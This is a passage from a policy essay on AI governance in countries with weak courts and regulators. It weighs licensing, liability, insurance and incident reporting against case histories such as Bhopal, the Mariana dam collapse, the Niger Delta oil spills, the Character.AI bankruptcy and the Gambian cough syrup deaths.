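The study measured driving skill rather than accidents, and it covered one city, Delhi, in the mid-2000s. Still, the official test was supposed to measure that skill, and Delhi's officials did not lack the expertise to judge it, since an examiner can see within minutes whether somebody can drive.

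### How a licence can select for payment

Suppose a careful lender spends $10,000 testing its AI agent and a careless lender spends nothing. A competent, honest regulator would license only the careful one. But if officials reject two thirds of applications regardless of quality, and a consultant with friends in the office can get any application approved for $5,000, both lenders will probably hire the consultant. The careful lender has spent $15,000 and the careless one $5,000, so the careless lender can charge less for its loans, and the careful one may skip the tests next year.

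In this situation, licences go to whoever will pay most for them. The bonus in Delhi made a licence more valuable without making anyone a better driver, and more bad drivers got licences as a result. An AI licence could be worth millions to a company that wants to release its product before a competitor does, so that company has the strongest reason to pay, and it may well have done the least testing.

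A consultant might be paid for knowing which phrases satisfy an official who can't interpret test results, rather than for arranging a bribe. Some consultants also do honest work, so widespread use of them doesn't prove that the regulator is corrupt.

A better check would be to retest a random sample of the AI systems the regulator approved and a sample of those it rejected. If the approved systems did no better than the rejected ones, the regulator would be granting licences on some basis other than safety. Testing only approved systems would not reveal an official who extorts money from good applicants.

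### Permits to open a business

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002), the study of 85 countries that Shleifer cites, counted the official steps an entrepreneur had to complete before a standard small company could operate legally. Canada required two steps and the Dominican Republic 21. On average, the process took 47 working days and cost 47% of annual income per person.

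The study did not find that countries with more steps had less water pollution, fewer deaths from accidental poisoning or more companies that met international quality standards, as would be expected if these rules kept bad companies out. They did have more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and the economists concluded that the rules mainly helped politicians and officials.

Those correlations have more than one plausible explanation. Corrupt officials may invent steps so they can charge for them. But a government whose courts can't punish fraud may also add steps because it has no better way to protect the public. Corruption and long procedures would then appear together even if the procedures did some good. Comparing countries with similar incomes doesn't solve this, because their courts can still be very different.

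The second explanation fits Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, in which regulation can work where lawsuits don't. If customers can't sue a lender that vanishes with their money, checking the owners' identity and capital before it opens may be the only protection they get. The economist Benito Arruñada objected in 2007 that measures of this kind count the cost of registration but ignore its benefits, such as reliable information for courts and creditors about who owns a company. The AI lender's customers would benefit from knowing whom to sue, which is a good reason to keep a reliable register but a much weaker reason to require 21 steps.

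The study also covered the general formalities of starting a company but not the special licences that dangerous industries need. Its warning therefore applies mostly to a permit that every business using AI would need, and less to a regulator that examines five or ten frontier models a year.

### Medicines

Medicine registration is a closer comparison for frontier models. Before a company can sell a drug, it has to give the regulator evidence on the drug's ingredients, manufacture and effects in patients. Specialists review the evidence and may inspect the factory. After approval, inspectors should still buy samples from pharmacies and send them to a laboratory.

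Many countries can't do all of this. The World Health Organization grades medicines regulators from 1 to 4, where 3 means a stable and well-functioning system. In the early 2020s, fewer than a third of its member states had a regulator at level 3 or above. Many of the other states rely partly on foreign regulators' decisions.

Tanzania's medicines regulator reached level 3 in 2018 and Nigeria's in 2022, despite Nigeria's low rank in the rule of law index. A government can evidently build a competent technical agency while its courts remain weak, which is encouraging for AI regulation. But medicines regulators had decades of practice and could use tests and standards that other countries had developed.

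In 2017 the World Health Organization pooled 100 studies covering about 48,000 samples of medicines and found that 10.5% of samples from low- and middle-income countries failed quality tests. *Prevalence and Estimated Economic Burden of Substandard and Falsified Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ozawa et al., 2018) puts the figure at 13.6%, and at 18.7% in Africa.

These estimates are rough because researchers often sample where they expect to find bad medicine. Failures in registration account for only part of the bad medicine they found, since a good medicine can also spoil in a hot storeroom after the regulator approves it.

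The World Health Organization distinguishes substandard medicines, which are authorised products that don't meet their quality standards, from falsified ones, whose sellers deliberately misrepresent what they are or where they come from. Stricter factory inspections would help with the first problem but do little to stop criminals who print fake boxes. Laboratory tests can often show that a tablet contains too little of its active ingredient but not why, so we can't determine from many surveys which problem is more common.

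AI models lack the agreed specifications that laboratories use to check tablets. Unlicensed copies are also easier to make than counterfeit medicines, which require ingredients, packaging and a route past customs. Anyone with enough disk space can copy an open-weight model. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the regulator has only a few versions to check, instead of thousands of batches from different factories.

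### Unsafe licence holders and unlicensed companies

When there are only a few large developers, the more likely failure is that a regulator licenses an unsafe applicant. These companies are easy to find because they need enormous data centres and want publicity and customers. Records from chip sellers and cloud companies could reveal some of the developers that are harder to find. But the large developers' models are very hard to assess, and these companies can afford to fight a refusal for years. A government may also hesitate to hold back a company it regards as a national asset.

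The exception is a model that the developer uses only internally. A law that requires approval for release may never apply to it, which is a good reason to cover internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. Most countries also can't license training that happens abroad, or stop people from downloading open-weight models.

When many companies deploy AI, the more likely failure is that companies never apply for a licence and nobody finds them. If 10,000 businesses use AI agents and an office of six can check 600 a year, a business without a licence has a 6% chance of a visit in any year. Regulators have a better chance of finding such companies in banking or medicine, where they already have a list of licensed companies and can add conditions about AI to existing permits.

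Even companies that do apply can overwhelm a regulator. Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022. By June 2025 it had received more than 700 applications and granted 153 licences.

A stricter licence can leave more unsafe agents in use because more companies operate without one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 lenders have unsafe agents, and that safe and unsafe lenders are equally likely to apply for a licence. If the licence is cheap, 900 lenders apply, and the assessment catches half of the unsafe ones. That leaves 135 unsafe agents with licences and 30 without, or 165 in total. If the licence is more expensive and its assessment catches 90% of unsafe applicants, but only 400 lenders apply, 12 unsafe agents get licences and 180 operate without one, or 192 in total.

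The difference would be larger if lenders with unsafe agents were more likely to stay away, as the dirtiest plants in Gujarat may have done when audits were due. Better detection would reverse the result, but it needs inspectors. A country with few inspectors and thousands of deployers should probably start with a cheap public register and save detailed assessments for the few systems that could do the most damage.

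## Liability: case histories of mass harm

Liability needs no company register or inspectors, because the people harmed bring the case themselves. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil makes perhaps the strongest argument for building AI governance around liability. He starts from the fact that developers create risks that mostly fall on other people. If developers had to pay for the harm, they would look for the cheapest ways to prevent it, and officials would not need to know what those were.

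### The argument for liability

Liability matters more for AI than for most industries, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A regulator can't require a precaution that nobody has invented, but a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to do the research.

Weil thinks only strict liability has this effect. Under negligence law, a developer that follows standard practice pays nothing, even if standard practice isn't good enough. Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply, because they don't have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

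Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost was $2 billion, so each plaintiff would get another $20 million in punitive damages.

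Punitive damages for near misses work as a deterrent only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they probably won't deter the most extreme risks.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil concedes that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. The ratio in the example is 200 to 1. Legislation could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The limit on very large awards rests on the constitutional right to due process, so an ordinary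 statute couldn't simply remove it.

In a country where companies can subvert the courts, another drawback of very large awards is that they give defendants more reason to put pressure on the judge. By Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, a $2 billion claim gives a defendant about 200 times as much reason to do so as a $10 million claim.

### What a claimant needs

The argument also assumes that victims can win and collect damages. A claimant needs evidence that the AI system caused the harm, which usually means logs that the company holds. They also need a lawyer who will work for years before anyone pays, and a court that rules soon enough for the money to help. The defendant has to be within the court's jurisdiction, and someone has to be able to enforce the judgment.

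The disasters at Bhopal, at Mariana and in the Niger Delta show how claimants fare at each of these steps. They are among the worst cases of industrial harm in the past half-century, and each involved a rich multinational and years of press coverage. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, that person can expect much less help. But companies fight enormous claims harder than ordinary ones, so a typical lawsuit probably takes less time than these did.

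### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, over the city. The Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths, and campaigners put the number several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the Indian firm that ran the plant.

Everyone knew where the gas at Bhopal had come from, but Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, and many victims had no medical records to prove their injuries. Victims could find lawyers, because American ones flew in within days to sign up clients. But in 1985 India passed a law that made its government the victims' only representative, so the victims no longer controlled their own case.

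The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that India's courts could not handle a case of this size. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the suit under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case if a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it. He required Union Carbide to accept the authority of the Indian courts and to agree in advance to pay whatever they awarded, but an appeals court removed the second condition.

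In India, Union Carbide spent more than a year contesting an order for interim payments. In February 1989, before any trial on who was to blame, the Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million. This was about a seventh of what the government had claimed, and Union Carbide's share price rose.

The settlement was based on an estimate of about 3,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries, but tribunals eventually compensated around 570,000 people. The settlement averaged roughly $800 per person. Tribunals began making individual awards in 1992, and most of the injured received 25,000 rupees. The fund gained from interest and a falling rupee, so in 2004 the court ordered a second payment of about the same size.

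In 1991 India's Supreme Court upheld the Bhopal settlement but revived the criminal charges that the settlement had ended. The government asked for more than $1 billion in extra compensation in 2010, and the Supreme Court refused in March 2023, 38 years after the leak. In the criminal case, a court convicted seven Indian former managers of negligence in 2010 and sentenced them to two years in prison. Union Carbide's former chairman, Warren Anderson, never stood trial and died in 2014.

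The small payments might not have been much larger if the New York court had kept the case. Shortly before the dismissal, some of the victims' American lawyers had provisionally agreed to settle for $350 million. But the dismissal removed the threat of an American jury, and after that Union Carbide could expect any Indian trial to last for decades.

### Mariana

In November 2015 the Fundão dam near Mariana, Brazil, collapsed and killed 19 people. Around 40 million cubic metres of mining waste poured into the Doce River. The dam belonged to Samarco, which Vale and the mining company BHP owned jointly. (Vale alone owned the dam at Brumadinho.)

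Brazil's own institutions obtained money, but slowly. The companies signed a first agreement in 2016, and the government reopened talks five years later, accusing them of not complying. According to DW (2024), the first deal was worth about a tenth as much as the one that replaced it in October 2024. BHP (2024) values the new deal at 170 billion reais ($31.7 billion), including 38 billion the companies had already spent and 100 billion they will pay over 20 years. Eligible fishermen and farmers get 95,000 reais each (about $17,000), and people whose water supply was affected get 13,018 (about $2,300).

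Meanwhile, over 600,000 Brazilians, along with towns and businesses, had sued BHP in London for an estimated £36 billion. BHP then consisted of two main companies, and the English courts could hear the case because one of them had its base in London, as ABC News' *Brazil reaches a $23 billion settlement with mining firms* explains. An English judge threw the case out as unmanageable in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived it in 2022.

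In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable both as a polluter, regardless of fault, and for its own negligence. Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* reports that the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May 2026. By then the two sides' costs had passed £300 million, including about £189 million for the claimants' lawyers.

The High Court has still not awarded any damages. According to *BHP refused permission to appeal UK judgment over 2015 Brazil dam collapse*, the trial on damages was due to begin in October 2026. It will now start in April 2027. Closing submissions are due in March 2028, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Court of Appeal shuts down BHP’s attempt to overturn Mariana liability judgment* (2026), so the claimants will have waited more than 12 years for a ruling on what BHP owes them.

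Many claimants have stopped waiting for the English case. BHP says about 240,000 have already accepted compensation in Brazil and will drop their English claims, according to The Northern Miner's *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling*. Parreiras (2026), in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*, reported that 442,000 were still represented in November.

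The claimants could not pay for the litigation themselves, so investors did, in return for a share of any winnings. De Paoli and Trivedi (2026), in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*, report that the fund North Wall Capital lent €178 million to the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead, and doubled its money in 2023 when another fund, Gramercy, refinanced the loan. Gramercy has since invested hundreds of millions more. By September 2026, the two funds were backing rival teams of lawyers who each wanted control of the case.

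That month a committee representing the claimants announced that it had dismissed the firm, now called PGMBM. The High Court ruled in October that the committee had no power to do this. The Court of Appeal has since agreed to hear the committee's challenge (Rose, 2026, *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*). BHP complains that the dispute has disrupted preparations for the damages trial (Law360, *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*).

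The English case may have helped people who never joined it, because the companies signed the Brazilian deal during the first week of the London trial. But they had been negotiating since early 2021, so nobody can say how much of the money resulted from the English case.

The criminal case in Brazil has taken almost as long. An appeals court convicted Samarco and three former managers nearly eleven years after the Mariana dam collapse but left the acquittals of Vale and BHP in place, according to *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026).

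### The Niger Delta

Shell's pipelines have leaked oil in the Niger Delta for decades, though thieves who drill into them cause many of the spills. Nigerian courts sometimes rule against Shell. The Ejama-Ebubu community sued in 1991 over a spill from around 1970 and won in 2010. Shell agreed to pay about $111 million in 2021, about 50 years after the spill. Other communities have lost their cases. Simon (2026), in *Pollution*, reports that the Federal High Court dismissed the Ekpetiama Kingdom's pollution suit against Shell in July 2026.

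Some communities have sued in London instead. About 15,600 fishermen from the town of Bodo sued there over two spills that happened in 2008, and Shell settled for £55 million in 2015. Amnesty International said that Shell had first offered the whole community £4,000. The Bodo case is the best evidence here of what a foreign court can do, because it ended within seven years of the spills and individual people received money.

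Two other communities, Bille and Ogale, have had a much harder time. They have about 50,000 residents between them and began legal action in 2015, according to *Nigerian communities set to have oil pollution High Court claims tried* (Parke, 2025). The parties spent the first six years disputing whether an English court could hear a claim against Shell's parent company. Two lower courts ruled that it could not, and the Supreme Court overruled them in 2021.

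The next dispute was over evidence, much of which is decades-old pipeline records. The communities have to show which spills did the damage and who caused them. Legalbrief's *Nigerians can sue Shell for third party oil spills* reports that lawyers had identified 85 spills by June 2025, when a judge ruled that Shell could be liable for spills that thieves had caused. The judge also held that a new claim arises each day the oil stays on the land, which makes it harder for Shell to argue that the communities sued too late.

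In 2026 another judge let the Bille claimants argue that Shell is liable for every spill in their area between 2011 and 2013, including spills that nobody has identified individually (Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell*). If the argument succeeds, residents won't have to match each ruined fishpond to a particular leak. The same approach would help a bank customer whose lender uses three different AI models, because the customer wouldn't have to prove which one caused the harm.

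The full trial is due to begin in March 2027 and last four months. The court will also examine allegations that Shell's witnesses gave misleading evidence earlier in the case, according to allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026). Shell argues that organised theft caused most of the damage, as Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reports. Shell has sold the Nigerian subsidiary that ran the pipelines, but the parent company remains a defendant, so the communities can still collect from it if they win.

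### When a foreign court can replace a local one

A foreign court can help victims if the defendant or its parent company is based or has assets in that court's country. BHP gave up its dual structure in 2022 and is now an Australian company, so victims of a later disaster would find it harder to sue it in London. Most developers of frontier models are American, so victims abroad would usually have to sue them in the United States.

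American judges can still decline to hear such cases, as Keenan did. English judges regained this power when Britain left the EU's rules on jurisdiction at the end of 2020, but they should hear a case if the claimants can't get justice at home. A Kenyan suing an American developer might therefore spend years proving that Kenya's courts are inadequate before a court examined the model.

The foreign court also still depends on local law. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* points out that the judgment applied Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. The claimants won partly because Brazil makes polluters strictly liable. If a country had no law on AI, even a better judge would have fewer legal grounds for finding a company liable.

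The biggest obstacle for most AI claims is cost. The Mariana case had cost £300 million by early 2026, nearly £500 for each original claimant, which was worth spending because the claim averages almost £60,000 per person. The lender's 4,000 customers lost $240,000 in total, and no investor would fund a case in London or California for a share of that.

Foreign suits could be cheaper in AI cases than in the oil and mud cases, because a court in another country can read an AI agent's logs as easily as a local one can, and nobody has to take samples from a riverbed. This depends on the company having kept the logs and on the court being able to make it hand them over.

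### What faster courts change

Few victims can sue abroad, so the speed of local courts matters more to most of them. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* report estimated that a standard commercial dispute took 164 days in Singapore, 1,445 in India and 1,711 in Greece. These are local lawyers' estimates for one simple type of case, so they are better for rough comparisons than for predictions.

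In the 1990s India set up special tribunals to help banks recover large debts faster, and they opened in different states at different times. In a 2009 paper, Sujata Visaria compared loans just above and below the tribunals' minimum size, before and after the tribunals opened. She found that they reduced late repayment by 28% and that banks then charged 1.4 to 2 percentage points less interest on new loans. Borrowers paid on time because they expected a quicker ruling, which is the kind of deterrence Weil wants from liability.

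Matthieu Chemin studied a 2002 reform in Pakistan that trained judges in some districts to manage their cases better. The judges resolved about a quarter more cases, and the rate at which new firms appeared rose by half. The increase in new firms is surprisingly large for a training programme, so other changes in those districts may have contributed. In Senegal, Florence Kondylis and Mattea Stein found that a four-month deadline for pre-trial hearings made judges faster with no measurable loss of quality.

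These studies are about loans and business disputes, and none measured safety. A bank knows who owes it money and how much, but someone denied a loan by a faulty model may not know that a model was involved. Faster courts can also favour whoever already uses them. In later work with two colleagues, Visaria found that India's tribunals led banks to lend more to wealthy borrowers and less to small ones.

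The studies still suggest that companies notice how long courts take. If the lender's customers could get a judgment in two years instead of ten, its gain from the delay would fall from $163,000 to about $49,000.

### Character.AI

Even a fast and honest court can't collect money from a company that has none. Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots act as companions and fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported that it had once been worth over $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

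These families were able to pursue their claims in court. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the first suit, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several cases on undisclosed terms.

People who still have claims are in a worse position. American bankruptcy law halts most lawsuits against the company, and victims with unsecured claims are paid after secured lenders and the lawyers who run the bankruptcy. Character.AI said in December that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. If ten families each won $10 million, their awards would total about three times the sale price. The buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets without the old debts, so the chatbots can keep running while the company that owes the money disappears.

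Whether claimants are compensated may depend more on a solvent co-defendant than on the verdict. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. Google can pay damages, but claimants have to show that it shares the blame. Insurance may also cover some claims. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly an AI company can become unable to pay damages, even in a country with strong courts. It is only one case, though, and it doesn't show whether liability made the company careful or careless.

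### Europe's repairs

The European Union has tried to make evidence easier to get. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Producers are liable for defects regardless of fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and this exemption probably covers some open-weight models.

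A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

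The presumption against a company that fails to produce evidence should suit countries with weak courts, because the judge only has to check whether the company handed over its logs, which is almost a bright-line test. Without the presumption, the judge has to force a powerful company to disclose the logs and then understand them. But a judge under pressure could still decide that the claim was never plausible and refuse to order disclosure.

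The directive also makes defendants easier to reach. If the producer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the producer's authorised representative, and in some cases the company that stored and shipped the product. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, but a model that customers use over the internet from servers abroad may have no importer, and a representative may have few assets.

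The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot could claim under it, but the lender's 4,000 customers and unfairly rejected loan applicants could not.

A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped those people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in ordinary negligence claims. It would have imposed disclosure duties for high-risk systems and created a presumption that the company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims now depend on each member state's law.

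### Compensation without a lawsuit

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law will increasingly fail as companies build AI in one country and run it in others. Tran looks for models in vaccine compensation, nuclear liability and financial crises, and finds some useful principles, such as strict liability and pooled funds. Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme, because rivalry between governments makes agreement unlikely.

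Existing compensation schemes show what this would involve. If a tanker spills oil, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. An international fund covers much of the rest. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into it, so victims can get money even if the shipowner is bankrupt. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a programme for 92 poorer countries compensated people seriously injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A small levy on each dose funded it.

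Both schemes remove the need for a lawyer, a local trial and a solvent defendant, but claimants still need evidence of harm. That evidence is easier to get when an oil slick is visible or a clinic has recorded the vaccination. Both schemes also depend on a product that somebody can count and charge for. Governments could charge AI developers according to their revenue or computing power, but people who download open-weight models would pay nothing. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite private AI companies when many AI products, unlike vaccines, don't benefit everyone.

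### Why insurance needs working courts

Weil would require developers to insure themselves for amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get affordable insurance for a model, or set aside enough capital itself, couldn't deploy it. This would address the problem of judgment-proof companies, which can't pay the damages they owe, because the money would be available before an accident.

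Insurers might also act as private regulators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs two opposing effects. Insurance makes companies less careful because somebody else will pay (moral hazard). But insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them and refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures lower risk more than moral hazard raises it.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that this will happen by default. Trout would prefer a law that requires the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk.

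The analysis assumes that courts work properly. An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, so where victims seldom win, it has little reason to care about safety. Suppose a lender's AI agent causes $100,000 of expected harm a year, and a $10,000 test would halve it. If victims recover all their losses, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 in claims and could offer the lender up to $50,000 off its premium for running the test. If victims recover only 3%, the insurer expects to pay $3,000 and could offer at most $1,500, so the lender won't pay for the test.

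Compulsory insurance can solve this problem only if the policy pays without a court judgment, for example whenever bank records show that an agent took money from a customer whose loan was up to date. Otherwise every lender would buy a cheap policy, and no insurer would inspect them. Trout similarly concludes that insurance works best alongside a no-fault system. Somebody must still make the insurer pay, but a regulator that licenses a handful of insurers may manage that better than a court with thousands of separate claims.

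### Certification in exchange for immunity

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using AI developers' fear of lawsuits to encourage them to meet a heightened standard of care. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet the standard. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers could compete, with safeguards against lowering standards to attract developers.

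Ball favors private bodies because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Weak states might also like the idea because they wouldn't have to hire the experts themselves. But a developer will pay for certification only if immunity is worth more to it than certification costs. If certification costs $5 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $50 million a year in misuse claims would accept, but one that expects to lose $50,000 would not. The places that most need a substitute for public regulators also tend to have weak courts, so the immunity they offer would be worth little to developers.

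Ball's proposal is meant for the United States, where developers do fear lawsuits, but it could affect people elsewhere if it became law. Someone in Lagos who lost their savings to a fraud run with an American model might have no hope of winning in a Nigerian court and sue in an American one instead. Depending on how the law was written, the developer's certificate could end that claim too.

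## Incident reporting: who reports and what the counts miss

Courts, insurers and regulators can only act on harm they know about. The company that caused an AI harm often holds the best evidence of it, so several laws require companies to report their own incidents. Compliance with these laws is harder to check than compliance with licensing rules. Anyone can ask to see a lender's licence, for example, but a lender that hides an incident looks the same as one that never had any.

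Companies also have a good reason to hide incidents. Suppose reporting one would cost a lender $100,000 in investigations, refunds and lost customers. If the lender stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same $100,000 plus a fine for concealment. If half of all concealed incidents come to light, a fine of just over $100,000 makes reporting cheaper. If only one in 20 does, the fine has to exceed $1.9 million. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million would persuade only companies that expect a report to cost them less than about $53,000.

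A government can also make reporting cheaper, for example by promising not to punish mistakes that a company reports on time. If that cut the cost of reporting to $20,000, while a lender caught hiding an incident still had to pay the full $100,000, the necessary fine would fall from $1.9 million to $300,000. But part of the cost is money the lender owes its customers, and waiving those debts would protect the lender at their expense.

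### Why fewer reports can mean more harm

The number of reports a regulator receives equals the number of incidents times the probability that someone detects an incident, times the probability that whoever detects it reports it.

Suppose country A has 1,000 incidents a year. People there detect 80% of them and report half of those, so the regulator receives 400 reports. Country B has 5,000 incidents, but people detect only 20% and report a tenth of those. Its regulator receives 100 reports, a quarter as many as country A's, despite five times as many incidents.

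Suppose country B opens a hotline that triples the reporting rate, while better safeguards cut the number of incidents by a fifth. Reports rise from 100 to 240, and a minister who looks only at the count may conclude that AI is getting more dangerous.

Epidemiologists estimate how many cases a count has missed by comparing two lists. If legal aid clinics know of 60 incidents, newspapers have covered 40, and 12 are on both lists, then the clinics caught 30% of the incidents in the newspapers. If they also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is about 200. The estimate will be too low if journalists get their stories from the clinics, because the lists will then overlap more than they would by chance. It also misses any harm that neither group could notice, such as a model unfairly rejecting loan applicants.

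### Side effects of medicines

Medicines regulators have decades of experience with this problem. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to a national centre, which can pass them on to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The organisation's usual benchmark for a working national system is 200 reports per million people a year. Lise Aagaard and colleagues found that, between 2000 and 2009, high-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million people a year, and low-income countries between 0 and 21.

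By October 2023 the World Health Organization's African region had sent about 416,000 of the 36.5 million reports in VigiBase, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. The region has around 1.2 billion people, so it had sent roughly 350 reports per million people over the life of the database, compared with about 5,300 per million in the rest of the world.

*Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems* cites estimates that side effects of medicines cause between 2.3% and 10% of hospital admissions in developed countries. At the lowest rate, a country with 500,000 admissions a year would have 11,500 caused by side effects. Yet *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries* lists five countries that received no reports in a year, and two, Laos and Lebanon, that received three. People in poor countries take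 fewer medicines, which explains some of this gap but surely not all of it.

National income isn't the whole explanation, since the countries with no reports included Qatar and Bahrain, while Thailand received 50,000 reports a year, or about 700 per million people. Some African countries have also quickly improved their reporting of reactions to vaccines. The minimum benchmark is ten reports per 100,000 surviving infants. According to *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring*, only 7 of the region's 47 countries met it in 2010, but 27 did in 2019, a slightly larger share than in Europe. Vaccination programmes often have their own staff and foreign funding, which probably helps.

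Most drug side effects go unreported in rich countries too. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies, mostly from such countries, and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. López-González and colleagues reviewed the reasons in 2009. The most common was ignorance, such as believing that only serious side effects need reporting. Health workers also lacked time, worried about looking foolish if they reported a suspicion, or thought that a single case wouldn't matter.

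A shorter form and some training would help with these problems more than a larger fine would. But fear of punishment is likely to matter more for AI than for medicine, because a company that reports its own AI agent is accusing itself, while a doctor who reports a bad medicine is usually accusing somebody else.

### The Gambian cough syrups

In June 2022 a shipment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia, a small West African country. Four of the products contained diethylene glycol, a cheap industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The News Minute's *After 66 child deaths, a clean chit, and a ‘vanishing act’* reports that the Gambian medicines regulator had accepted the manufacturer's own quality certificates. Two Indian states had already recorded failed tests of Maiden's products in a government database, and Vietnam had blacklisted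 the company years earlier, but the import still went ahead.

Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023), in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, give the dates of what followed:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since import |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | The syrups arrive | 0 |
| 26 July | A kidney specialist at the only teaching hospital alerts the health ministry | 35 |
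| 12 August | The ministry has counted 30 deaths | 52 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for help | 63 |
| 7 September | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrup | 78 |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends all imports from Maiden | 105 |
| 5 October | The World Health Organization warns other countries | 106 |

By the end of September, 66 of the 78 children with suspected cases had died. Doctors had at first treated children for malaria, asthma and meningitis, according to DW. The Gambia kept no figures on kidney injuries, so the alert depended on one specialist thinking there were too many cases. Investigators reached bereaved families an average of 33 days after the death, and only 14 of the 26 caregivers they asked about medicines could name the manufacturer of at least one.

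The Gambia also had no laboratory that could test the syrups. Chemistry World reports that samples went to Senegal and Ghana, while The News Minute lists laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland. More than half of the deaths entered the ministry's count after 12 August, so a local laboratory might have saved many children. President Adama Barrow opened one in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026).

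India's government disputed the cause. An Indian laboratory found no contamination in samples of the four syrups, contradicting the laboratories abroad. A lawyer then alleged that Maiden had bribed an official to swap the Indian samples. The state's current drug controller says the allegation is made up, and the state has not announced what its investigation found.

*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the sick children had taken one of the four syrups, compared with 6% of other children from the same villages. India's health minister pointed out that the sick children had had diarrhoea, which had spread after floods, but they were less likely than the other children to live in flooded areas.

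In October 2022, Indian authorities halted production at the main factory of Maiden, a company linked to children's deaths, and they later cancelled its licence. Its revenue fell from about $4.5 million in 2022–23 to nothing two years later. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) says that Maiden and two other companies linked to children's deaths have faced no consequences in India, which is too strong in Maiden's case.

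The courts have achieved much less. In 2023, nineteen families sued Maiden, its Gambian distributor and three government bodies for about $70,000 per child, or $1.3 million in total. Maiden did not answer the summons, even after the families' lawyers got permission to publish it in an Indian newspaper. In 2025 it changed its name to CureClip, and by then its property and equipment were worth only about $200,000. The case was at final written arguments in July 2026, according to The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026). Deccan Herald reports that earlier cases in India over Maiden's substandard drugs took nine and 12 years.

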